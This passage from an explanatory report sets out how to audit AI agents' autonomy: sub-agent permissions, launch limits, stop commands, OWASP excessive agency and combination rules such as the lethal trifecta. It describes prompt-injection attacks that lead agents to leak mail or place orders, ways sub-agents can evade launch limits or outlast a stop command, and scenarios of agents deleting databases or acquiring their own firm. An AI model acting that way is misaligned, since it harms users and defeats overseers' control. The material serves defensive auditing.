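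An agent that runs persistently also fails less predictably. Reid and colleagues point out that in many settings, succeeding consistently across repeated trials matters more than being able to succeed at all. If an agent handles an office's morning orders correctly 98% of the time, and the mornings are independent, the chance of a month of 22 working days without a mistake is 0.98²² ≈ 0.64, so roughly one month in three will include at least one bad morning. Reid and colleagues also note that in long-horizon planning, where there is no ground truth to check a plan against, early errors compound over later steps. Errors therefore have more time to compound in an agent that runs for a week without review than in one that starts fresh each day.

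Programs with fixed behavior can also cause trouble by launching others. A faulty program can start copies of itself until the computer stops responding, which is one reason Unix lets administrators limit the number of processes per user. That limit still works on an agent's local processes, but it doesn't cover agents that run on somebody else's servers.

### Handing work to a sub-agent

Suppose the purchasing agent has to compare toner prices from ten suppliers and starts a sub-agent for each. It gives each sub-agent a task, a budget and some means of access.

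The parent agent writes the sub-agent's task as a message. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation history and returns only its final message to the parent. If a buyer told the parent earlier that one supplier was off limits, the sub-agent receives that rule only if the parent repeats it or it appears in a standing instruction file the sub-agent loads. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach a sub-agent that doesn't load those files.

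The budget can be a number of steps, an amount of money or a length of time. Claude Code lets a sub-agent's definition set a maximum number of turns, after which the sub-agent stops and the parent receives its partial output. But the parent can then resume it, so the maximum doesn't cap the total number of turns. Sub-agents' requests also count toward the main conversation's usage limits, which are a firmer constraint.

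Access can be narrower than the parent's, equal to it or wider.

| Child's access | How it happens in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Narrower | The definition allows only tools for reading and searching files |
| Equal | The child is a "fork", which inherits the parent's conversation and exactly the same tools |
| Wider | The definition connects an MCP server that the parent doesn't have, or lets the child edit files without the prompts that the parent needs |

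By default, a sub-agent has slightly fewer tools than its parent, because background sub-agents lose some built-in ones. But they keep the command line, file editing and every MCP tool, which include most of the tools that could do damage. A sub-agent that references an MCP server its parent already uses shares the parent's connection, so their requests may be indistinguishable to the server.

An agent with few permissions of its own can still have wide effects if it can start a sub-agent with more access. The parent writes the sub-agent's instructions, so it can bring about whatever the sub-agent can do. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the sub-agent's permissions become part of the parent's authority. An auditor should therefore count the access of every sub-agent the parent can start.

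According to Claude Code's documentation, if the parent agent runs in a mode that accepts file edits automatically, every sub-agent does too, even if its own definition sets a stricter mode. When a background sub-agent requests permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant applies to every agent in the session, including the parent, though the user may think it applies only to that sub-agent.

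Open-ended tools can also undermine restrictions on a sub-agent. One of Anthropic's sample definitions, `no-writes`, removes the tools for writing and editing files but leaves the command line, which can do both. Claude Code enforces a list of permitted sub-agent types, such as "may start only researchers", for the main agent but ignores the list in a sub-agent's definition, so a sub-agent with permission to launch others can start types not on the list.

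Grida, in its guide to building agent software, takes a stricter approach and defines a sub-agent's effective permissions as an intersection. Under such a rule the child gets only what both its parent and its own definition allow:

child's access = parent's access ∩ child's definition

If an agent can give its children only permissions it already holds, access can shrink with each generation but never grow. An auditor who knows the limits of the first agent's direct access then knows that its descendants' direct access falls within the same limits. The drawback is that the first agent must hold every permission that any descendant will need, even for one small task. Letting a child have a tool that its parent lacks, such as a browser for testing, keeps that tool out of the parent's longer conversation. This is useful if the child is well confined, though the parent still directs the child.

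A shared service account can hide who asked for an action, and delegation makes tracing harder. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, Immuta's chief information security officer, points out that the employee who made the original request may have no idea which systems the agent's helpers accessed. He would apply least privilege at each handover and end the access when the task ends. Immuta sells data-access controls, but an auditor can test his point by trying to trace a logged action back to the person who asked for it.

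### The arithmetic of launching

If each agent may start b others, down to a depth of d, the largest possible number of agents is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1), for b greater than 1

With b = 5 and d = 3, the first agent starts 5 agents, those 5 start 25, and those 25 start 125, so one click by the buyer could start 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

| Limits in force | Most agents, including the first |
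|---|---|
| 5 launches each, depth 3 | 156 |
| 5 launches each, depth 2 | 31 |
| 5 launches each, depth 1 | 6 |
| 5 launches each, depth 5 | 3,906 |
| 4 launches each, depth 3 | 85 |
| 5 launches each, depth 3, at most 50 in total | 50 |
| 5 launches each, depth 3, shared budget of $20, each agent costing $0.50 | 40 |

Depth has the greatest effect, since each extra layer multiplies the number of agents by about five. Grida recommends a default depth limit of 5 and Claude Code's default is 3, so Grida's limit would allow about 25 times as many agents here. A cap on the total number of agents or a shared budget is easier to reason about, because it holds whatever shape the tree takes.

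The figure of 156 holds if each agent can start at most five others in its lifetime. If the limit is five at a time, an agent can replace each child that finishes, so 156 is only the maximum running at once. Claude Code's main limit is of this second kind. By default, a session can run 20 sub-agents at once, with no cap on the total it starts. If each takes six minutes, that allows 200 an hour and 1,600 in an eight-hour day. The limit doesn't apply in sessions that use the "ultracode" setting, and resuming a finished sub-agent takes a slot without checking the limit.

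The limit blocks only launches through Claude Code's own tool for starting agents. An agent with command-line access could try to start a new session by running `claude -p`, and that session would probably have its own launch count. Whoever sets a launch limit should also test it from the command line.

A budget limits total spending only if the agents share it. Suppose the buyer gives the first agent $10 and the harness copies that allowance to each new agent. The full tree could then spend 156 × $10 = $1,560. If every agent draws on one pool, the tree can spend at most $10, but something outside the agents has to keep the running total, as with payment budgets.

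Published limits can also be out of date. claudefa.st's *Nested subagents*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, reports that when Anthropic first let sub-agents start their own, the official documentation still ruled this out in three places. An auditor who relied on the documentation and assumed that each agent could launch five sub-agents would have calculated 6 agents in total, but nesting to a depth of 3 allows 156. The current documentation describes nesting correctly, but a quick test with a real sub-agent is better evidence than the documentation.

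### Thirty thousand agents at once

Some organisations already run far more than 156 agents at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on the agents the company uses internally. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Fewer than 200 full trees of 156 agents would reach that number.

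The company says a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Across 30,000 agents, a billion decisions a month is about one every 80 seconds for each agent. People could not approve actions at that rate. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to humans.

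These are Anthropic's own figures for one company and one platform. The total of 30,000 shows the scale but not how long each agent ran, and it doesn't separate agents that people started from those that other agents started.

### Measuring persistence

To measure how long an agent runs without renewed instruction, an auditor should first record both its longest continuous run and the time since its last instruction. If the ordering deployment works for ten minutes each morning, its longest run is ten minutes, but the buyer may have last instructed it six months ago. Approving an order shouldn't count as a new instruction, because the buyer can approve orders for months without reconsidering whether the agent should still be running.

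The total hours worked by a group of agents differ from the time each agent ran. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine Claude agents that worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem for 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing. If they shared the time equally, each ran for about 89 hours, or nearly four days.

Running time also differs from the "time horizons" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports for new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR measures task length by how long the task takes human professionals. The figure describes a model's ability, which doesn't determine its running time, since an office can let a weak model run for a month or stop a strong one after ten minutes.

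The second quantity is the number of live processes. The auditor should take it from the operating system and the model provider's request log, since a user's screen may not show every process. Claude Code, for example, removes a successful sub-agent from its panel as soon as it finishes, even if a shell command it started is still running. The peak matters more than the average, and a daily count would miss a tree of 156 processes that ran for ten minutes.

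To find out what survives a restart, the auditor can restart the machine, leave it alone for one full cycle of its longest schedule, and list what has come back. The list should include schedules, event triggers, memory files and edited definitions, as well as running programs. Restarting the machine will not stop programs that the agent put on a hosting service.

The auditor should also check whether a session's limits still apply after it resumes. Claude Code lets a user run a whole session under one sub-agent's definition, such as a reviewer that can only read, and restores those restrictions when the session resumes. But if someone has deleted the definition before then, the session continues with the default tools and shows a warning, which nobody will see in an unattended run.

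### Whether a stop reaches everything

Shavit and colleagues treat the ability to turn an agent off as a crude but critical backstop. They want the user to be able to halt one category of actions, for instance by revoking financial credentials, or to stop the agent entirely. They suggest extending this requirement to every sub-agent the agent has started, so that the original user can shut them all down gracefully. They leave open how to ensure that agents start only sub-agents that a user can turn off.

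Ending one of an agent's processes doesn't necessarily end the others. In Claude Code, pressing Esc at a background sub-agent's permission prompt denies that one action, but the sub-agent keeps running. A sub-agent can also leave a shell command running after its own turn ends. In scripted sessions with certain settings, a nested sub-agent can outlast the one that started it and report to the main conversation instead. These behaviors aren't defects, since people want long tests to continue in the background.

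An office can test its stop command by having every agent in a full tree write the time to its own file every ten seconds, issuing the command, and looking for files that keep growing. If three of the 156 files do, the command reached 98% of the agents, but an agent that is still running can launch more. An agent in the first layer could have had 5 children and 25 grandchildren, and if the limit counts only running children, it can start all 30 again. A reliable stop therefore blocks new launches before ending processes. It also has to cancel schedules and triggers and revoke credentials, since a refresh token stays valid after the process using it ends.

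Stopping in the middle of a task can also do harm. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent arranging a meeting for five people that has sent only two invitations. They propose that agents prepare a fallback, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. The fallback has to keep working after the stop, so the office needs to exempt it by name, and someone should check that it can't do anything else. They also want the agent to have no means of blocking or interfering with a shutdown that the user has ordered. An agent that can edit its own schedules or the code that carries out the stop fails that condition, whatever its instructions are.

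The user may be unable or unwilling to stop the system, so Shavit and colleagues suggest that the company deploying it and the data centre operator should be able to do so too. The system could also shut down automatically when a risk indicator passes a threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. The number of live processes would be a natural indicator. Data centre operators would need to know roughly what they are running, which would reduce privacy.

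How much an organisation can stop also depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared platforms and the open internet, where no single organisation can act on the whole system. If the purchasing agent passes a job to a supplier's agent, the office can stop its own agent and withdraw the request, but only the supplier can stop the other one.

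## Excessive agency in security frameworks

An organization has less damage to stop or repair if its agent has only the access its work requires. OWASP calls access beyond this excessive agency, and defines it as the vulnerability that lets an application built on a language model take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition applies whatever the cause, including a badly written prompt or an attacker's email. An auditor can therefore examine what would happen if a model misbehaved without answering the hard question of why it might.

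### From LLM08 to LLM03

Excessive agency has been in every edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks, and has risen each time. OWASP's lists have no legal force, but according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline.

| Edition | Number for excessive agency | What the 2026 edition lists under that number |
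|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure |
| 2025, dated November 2024 | LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption |
| 2026, dated 3 August 2026 | LLM03 | Excessive Agency |

An audit report that cites "LLM06" without a year is therefore ambiguous.

*LLM08*, OWASP's 2023 text, advised developers to have a person approve all actions before the application takes them. The 2025 edition asked for approval of high-impact actions only. The 2023 wording would require the buyer to approve every order that the ordering deployment sends, while the 2025 wording lets the office allow orders under £200 through if it considers them low-impact, a term OWASP does not define. The 2025 edition also adds a compromised peer agent to the possible triggers. It dropped a separate entry on badly designed plugins, and Respan reports that the excessive agency entry absorbed the part about what a tool may do.

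The 2026 entry keeps the same three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. According to Respan, the main change is where the safeguards go. Trusted code should hold the credentials and the ability to change anything, and each operation should get only the privileges it needs. A policy engine, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, should check the intent and arguments of each privileged call again when the call is executed. In the office, such an engine would compare the supplier and the amount with the buyer's approval just before an order is sent. OWASP had already told developers in 2025 not to let the model decide what it may do, so the new entry elaborates on that advice more than it changes direction.

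### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions by a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them (86%) were detailed enough for its classifiers to sort. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners.

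The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation and prompt injection. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh overall. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The project's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count alone can't confirm it, because a small risk would also produce a low count.

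OWASP probably used more detailed data than places in the vote and the record, such as vote totals, or adjusted the ranking afterwards. A weighted average of places would give prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, a score of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 or worse. Sensitive information disclosure, where vote and record agreed, would score 2 if it came second in both, and would have finished first instead of second.

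The practitioner vote and the incident record both supported ranking excessive agency higher. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls its rise the biggest on the list, but its own figures show excessive agency rising three places and unbounded consumption four. Since the incidents carry only a quarter of the weight and agreed with the vote, the vote must account for most of the rise.

The entry can rise in rank without any particular agent becoming riskier, because incidents roughly double if firms deploy twice as many agents and nothing else changes. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, gives this kind of explanation. He says most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file access were the norm. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* goes further and takes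 the rise as the clearest signal that "loss now concentrates in autonomy". But the entry covers three causes, and its rank does not show which of them led to the losses.

### The three causes in one mailbox

OWASP illustrates the causes of excessive agency with a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read mail, but the extension the developer chose can also send it. An attacker emails the user instructions for the model, which then searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. Each cause has a different remedy with its own weakness.

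| Cause | In the example | OWASP's remedy | How sending could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The extension includes a send function | Use an extension that only reads mail | Another tool, such as a browser, uses the same login |
| Excessive permissions | The login allows sending | Connect through OAuth with a read-only scope | The agent finds a different credential |
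| Excessive autonomy | Nobody reviews outgoing mail | The user reviews each draft and presses "send" | The user presses "send" without reading |

The attack succeeds unattended only if all three causes are present, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. OWASP still treats each one as a defect. A send function behind a read-only credential is harmless until someone reconnects the extension with a broader login, and the person who controls that login may not know the function exists.

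OWASP's other examples show how excessive functionality differs from excessive permissions. Functionality is excessive when a developer tries out an extension, replaces it with a better one and leaves the first available to the model, even if both work perfectly. Permissions are excessive when an extension meant for reading a database logs in with an identity that can also update, insert and delete records. They are also excessive when an extension that reads the current user's documents connects through an account that can open everybody's.

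In this scheme, excessive autonomy means only the failure to verify and approve high-impact actions independently. OWASP's one example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking. Of the eight preventive measures in the 2025 text, three restrict tools and functions (including the advice to avoid open-ended tools), two restrict credentials and one adds human approval. The other two, secure coding and checking every request in the system that receives it, don't correspond to any single cause.

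Approval prevents little if it is vague. Identra's *What is excessive agency?*, a vendor glossary entry, recommends that approval cover the exact operation and target, so that permission to draft a supplier update does not authorise submitting it. If the target or arguments change after the review, a person should decide again. The policy engine in the 2026 entry can enforce this.

### Preventing harm and limiting it

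According to OWASP, two measures limit the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it: logging and monitoring the activity of extensions and connected systems, and rate limiting. Rate limiting caps the number of actions in a given period, which allows more time to detect problems through monitoring. If the mail assistant sends one message a second and somebody notices after two hours, it has sent 7,200 messages. With a cap of ten an hour, it would have sent 20.

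Rate limits help when harm grows with the number of actions, as in the attack in OWASP's 2023 text, where the assistant sent spam. In 2025 OWASP changed the attack to the theft of private information but kept the suggestion to limit the sending rate. A single forwarded message can contain a password or a contract, and a cap of ten messages an hour would let it through. Rate limits would also not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in a single call.

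The 2026 edition puts even more weight on access. Invicti quotes its central advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs he thinks this is sound because nobody can guarantee what a model will do with untrusted text, but deterministic permissions can limit what it is able to do after being fooled.

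Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its rank. He argues in the same article that a system needs enough agency to repair its own security gaps, and that restricting its agency makes it less capable and less secure. He also says that an agent generates new behaviour on every run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

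His second argument counts against approval steps and reviews of expected behaviour, but not against a read-only credential, which blocks every attempt to send without anyone having to predict it. The first argument is stronger, because an agent that repairs servers needs to change them. However, that access would not be excessive in OWASP's terms, since the task requires it. Fast feedback can help restore a broken server, but it comes too late for some harms, such as the theft of a file.

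### When the model is an actor

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, while the agentic list applies when the model has tools, keeps memory between sessions and causes effects in other systems. Many real incidents fall near the boundary, and OWASP advises reading both lists. The purchasing agent has tools in all three deployments, so even the cautious drafting version falls partly under the agentic list.

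That list covers excessive agency in several entries. The second, tool misuse and exploitation, is about agents using legitimate tools in unsafe or unintended ways. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. If the agent needs its email tool to do its job, the tool can't be removed. The remaining controls are narrower permissions, such as a list of allowed recipients, and a check on each high-impact use.

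The third entry, identity and privilege abuse, concerns rights that an agent inherits, keeps or borrows. If the purchasing agent acts with the buyer's login, or asks a sub-agent that holds the company card to settle an invoice, an attacker who controls the agent's input can use those rights. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, except that any of several agents can be the deputy. Access tokens make it worse, because a service typically decides once what a token allows and then accepts every call within that scope until the token expires. OWASP recommends authorising each action separately through a central policy engine. In the ordering deployment, the service would then check every order.

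OWASP (2026) has since taken over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to turn such guidance into controls that operate while an agent runs. These controls also help with measurement, because they leave a record of the actions they block.

### Agency and autonomy in the AWS matrix

The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, which Amazon Web Services published in November 2025, separates agency from autonomy, which OWASP puts under one heading. It defines agency as the range of actions a system can and may take, and autonomy as how far the system decides and acts without a person. The matrix sorts systems into four scopes, which would apply to the purchasing agent roughly as follows.

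| Scope | Who starts it and who approves | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | A person starts it, and it changes nothing | A version that only answers questions about stock |
| 2. Prescribed agency | A person starts it and approves every change | The drafting deployment |
| 3. Supervised agency | A person starts it, and it then acts without further approval | The ordering deployment, if the buyer started it each morning |
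| 4. Full agency | It starts itself and runs with little oversight | The open-ended deployment |

The ordering deployment is hard to classify because it runs on a schedule. If setting the schedule counts as a person starting the agent, the deployment belongs in scope 3. If not, it belongs in scope 4 with an agent that has a company card and a command line, even though the ordering deployment can only send small orders to ten suppliers. The scopes are named after agency, but the boundaries between them depend mostly on who starts the system and who approves its changes, which is closer to what AWS calls autonomy. An auditor would need a separate list of tools and credentials to tell two scope 4 agents apart.

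### Excess needs a task

OWASP describes every excess by comparison with what the "intended operation" of the system needs. Measuring it therefore takes two lists, the access the agent has (A) and the access the task requires (T). The excess is whatever is in the first list and missing from the second:

excess = A \ T

Identra also recommends first defining the business task as a set of permitted actions, then comparing that set with the tools, credentials and connected systems available to the agent.

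The result depends heavily on the wording of the task. Suppose an agent can do eight things: read supplier mail, read the stock database, save drafts, reply to known suppliers, record deliveries, send orders under £200, edit any stock record and open accounts with new suppliers.

| Written task | Actions needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| "Draft orders for the buyer to send" | 3 | 5 |
| "Order routine supplies from listed suppliers" | 6 | 2 |
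| "Handle the office's purchasing" | 8 | 0 |

The agent is identical in all three rows. An office can reduce the agent's excess agency to zero by rewriting one sentence of the task statement, without removing any permissions. An auditor should therefore check who wrote the task statement and whether they wrote it before or after choosing the tools.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists least privilege among eight design principles for shared computers. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Another of the eight, complete mediation, requires checking every access to every object, and OWASP cites it by name. Excessive agency extends least privilege, because a program with minimal privileges can still have functions it doesn't need and can still take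 a serious but necessary action without anyone's approval.

Saltzer and Schroeder could assume that "the job" was definite. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the access it needs depends on which steps it chooses, and there may be no single least set of privileges. For example, the purchasing agent can get toner prices from suppliers' messages or from their websites. Either source is enough, and neither kind of access includes the other. Choosing between them requires judging whether access to the mailbox is more dangerous than access to the web, which the definition doesn't address.

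The problem is worse for a general-purpose agent because it has no written task. The maker of a personal assistant or a coding agent cannot know what users will ask for, so almost any tool might be necessary for someone. One solution is to treat each request as a task and issue credentials for that request alone, as in Biometric Update's dashboard example, which permits a single submission. This works when the request is precise. A request such as "Sort out the toner" does not specify a list of actions, and if the agent draws up the list, it is setting its own limits. An auditor can still measure such an agent's access, but cannot determine how much of it is excessive until somebody writes down what the agent is for.

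### The frameworks as measures of autonomy

Security teams look for access they can remove without losing anything, so excess is a bad measure of autonomy. Suppose the drafting deployment's mail extension has a send function that its credential blocks. Under OWASP's scheme, this is a defect, although the agent can't send anything. The open-ended deployment can spend money and start further agents, but if its written task is to run the office's purchasing, an auditor may find no surplus functions or permissions, only missing approvals. An office that ranked its deployments' autonomy by counting surplus functions and permissions would put the drafting agent above the open-ended one.

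None of the frameworks sets a threshold. OWASP asks for "the minimum necessary" and for approval of "high-impact" actions, but leaves the developer to define both. An office that allows unapproved orders up to £200 and one that allows them up to £20,000 could both say they follow the advice. CyberSaint notes that neither OWASP list is a compliance framework, though people can map both to frameworks that are. The three causes of excessive agency are still useful as headings for a record of one deployment, because an auditor can check a tool list, a credential's scope and an approval setting separately.

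Even that record would omit quantities, which OWASP covers in a separate entry, unbounded consumption. That entry includes runaway computing costs, whether an attacker or a loop causes them. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, in ReversingLabs, recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, and circuit breakers that halt abnormal use. The accounting agent that ran up a bill of about $50,000 needed its formatting tool and had permission to call it. An audit for surplus tools and credentials could have passed that agent, because the missing control was a limit on the number of attempts.

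## Combining permissions into a measure of autonomy

A permission profile is a structured record of what one deployed agent may do, including its limits and approval settings. An office that keeps a profile for each agent still has to decide which agent to supervise most closely. To do so, it can work through a checklist, add up scores, take the highest single score, or prohibit certain combinations of permissions.

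### Two agents with the same total

Suppose the office scores its agents from 0 to 3 on five permissions, using levels it made up itself.

| Score | Write access | Spending | Accounts | Persistence | Launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Opens none | Runs when a person starts it | Starts no agents |
| 1 | Adds to one table | Up to £200 a month | At three approved services | Runs on a fixed schedule | Up to 5 agents a day |
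| 2 | Edits any record | Up to £2,000 a month | At any service of an approved type | Also runs when outside events trigger it | Up to 50 agents a day |
| 3 | Deletes any record | No limit | Anywhere | Sets its own schedule | No limit |

A clean-up agent removes discontinued products from the stock database. It can delete any record (a score of 3) and starts whenever a warehouse scanner reports a delivery (2), but it can't make payments, open accounts or start other agents. A sourcing agent looks for new suppliers and scores 1 on everything. One of its three approved services is a hosting company.

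| Rule | Clean-up agent | Sourcing agent | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Highest single score | 3 | 1 | Clean-up agent |
| Checklist: permissions held, out of five | 2 | 5 | Sourcing agent |
| No agent may pay, open accounts and start agents | Passes | Fails | Sourcing agent |

Either agent could reasonably be ranked higher. The clean-up agent can empty the stock database, which is worse than anything the sourcing agent can do with any single permission. But the sourcing agent can combine its permissions to open a hosting account, rent a server for less than £200 and run further agents there, out of reach of the office's stop command.

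The tie depends on how the office numbered the levels. The numbers put the levels in order but don't measure how much worse each one is than the last. If the office renumbers them 0, 1, 2 and 5, the order stays the same but the clean-up agent leads by 7 to 5. With 0, 2, 3 and 4, the sourcing agent leads by 10 to 7. Ranking agents by their highest single score gives the same order under any such renumbering, provided a 3 for spending is about as serious as a 3 for write access. However, an agent with a 3 in every column would then score the same as the clean-up agent.

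Checklists are quick to complete and easy for outsiders to compare. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) includes one for chief information security officers. However, yes-or-no questions don't record amounts, so an agent that can spend £200 a month and an agent with no limit both count as able to spend.

Donnat objects to reducing autonomy to a single number. Donnat splits it into eight dimensions, such as planning, execution and managing other agents, and argues that agents with the same total can have fundamentally different risk profiles. Donnat recommends keeping all eight values and writing rules about how they interact.

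### Forbidden combinations

The best-known rule of this kind concerns data theft through prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs the untrusted content to put instructions in front of the model, the private data to have something to steal, and the external communication to get it out. The combination is dangerous because a language model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from those in the content it reads.

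Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which had all three properties on its own. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. A tool's maker can fix a case like this, usually by closing the outgoing channel. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers, and no maker controls the combination.

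Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a deployment rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third item because it also covers changing records.

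The drafting deployment of the purchasing agent has A and B but not C. It has A because strangers can write to the mailbox it reads, and it lacks C because the buyer sends its drafts. The open-ended deployment has all three. The ordering deployment is less clear. Meta accepts an email agent with A and B that can send mail without approval only to trusted recipients, and the ten listed suppliers might qualify as trusted. But a listed supplier could itself send the malicious message and receive the competitor's price list in reply.

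Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent could browse the internet first and then get access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that Meta's diagram of the rule marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent with both can do harm without any private data. For example, a supplier's message could persuade an agent with no access to secrets to order 500 chairs. He concedes that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

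The rule also misses ordinary mistakes, because it is designed to stop attackers. Meta considers an internal coding agent with B and C acceptable if it reads only data from vetted authors. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably have passed for the same reason, since no account of the incident mentions an attacker. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't address.

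An auditor has to apply any such rule to effective access. The drafting deployment lacks property C on its declared list but gains it through the nightly job that runs scripts from the drafts folder. A similar problem arises when an agent that reads strangers' mail writes the instructions for a sub-agent that can see private data and send messages. Each has at most two properties in its own session, but an attacker's text can pass from one to the other, so the auditor should treat them as one system.

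Combination rules can cover more than prompt injection. One of Donnat's illustrative rules would let an agent that can start sub-agents make ordinary payments but deny it credit and shares unless a verified human also authorises them. The paper defends this rule with a deliberately extreme scenario, in which an agent multiplies its revenue through sub-agents, borrows against it and buys a majority of the firm that deployed it. Denying the agent credit would stop it at the borrowing step.

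Another of Donnat's scenarios shows why one check is not enough. A firm lifts its trading agent's position limits and gives it access to derivatives platforms. Later, regulators allow automated systems to enter binding contracts, and clearing houses start accepting their positions. Neither change looks alarming on its own, and the second happens outside the firm.

### Scoring autonomy from the code

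These rules assume that someone has already filled in the profile. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers could score an agent by reading its code without running it. They used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and defined five attributes with three levels each. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, describe an agent's impact, and the other three describe oversight.

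For most attributes, the reviewers looked for particular settings. Code execution, for example, counts as enabled unless the developer has switched it off. Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen, five chosen for their popularity and five for their significance, then agreed on a consensus score. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

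| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at highest | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs arbitrary code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interaction has no set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
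| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. The low kappa for actions, 0.30, is a concern because that attribute is the closest to a list of permissions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add custom tools or other frameworks that the AutoGen settings don't show. The low figure may also be partly due to how kappa corrects for chance, since raters often agree by chance when eight applications in ten share a level. If the raters' own scores were spread like the consensus, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that two raters agreed about 78% of the time.

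Cihon and colleagues don't add the levels up, and doing so can hide differences in permissions between real applications. If the levels count as 0, 1 and 2, Composio and AutoTx both score 6 out of 10. Composio runs arbitrary code with access to the local machine, while AutoTx uses preset tools inside a container, a kind of sandbox. AutoTx reaches the same total because its orchestration is looser and it gives users less visibility.

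Some settings are misleading. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult the user may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An application can also include one agent that talks to the user and several others that never do. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after several searches, and conclude that the answer may depend on what each approval covers.

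Code inspection takes few resources and avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent, so it suits surveys of many open-source projects. But the same code can run with a read-only key in one office and an administrator's key in another, and the settings in this study would give both deployments the same score.

### Empowerment: counting what an agent can bring about

Another approach replaces invented levels with a quantity from information theory. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a measure, introduced in 2005, of how much an organism or robot can influence its surroundings. The paper opens with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available.

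Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions A and the resulting states S:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, before anyone knows which action the agent took. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so it describes what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

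If each action has exactly one outcome, H(S|A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. An agent with 8 reachable outcomes therefore has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit.

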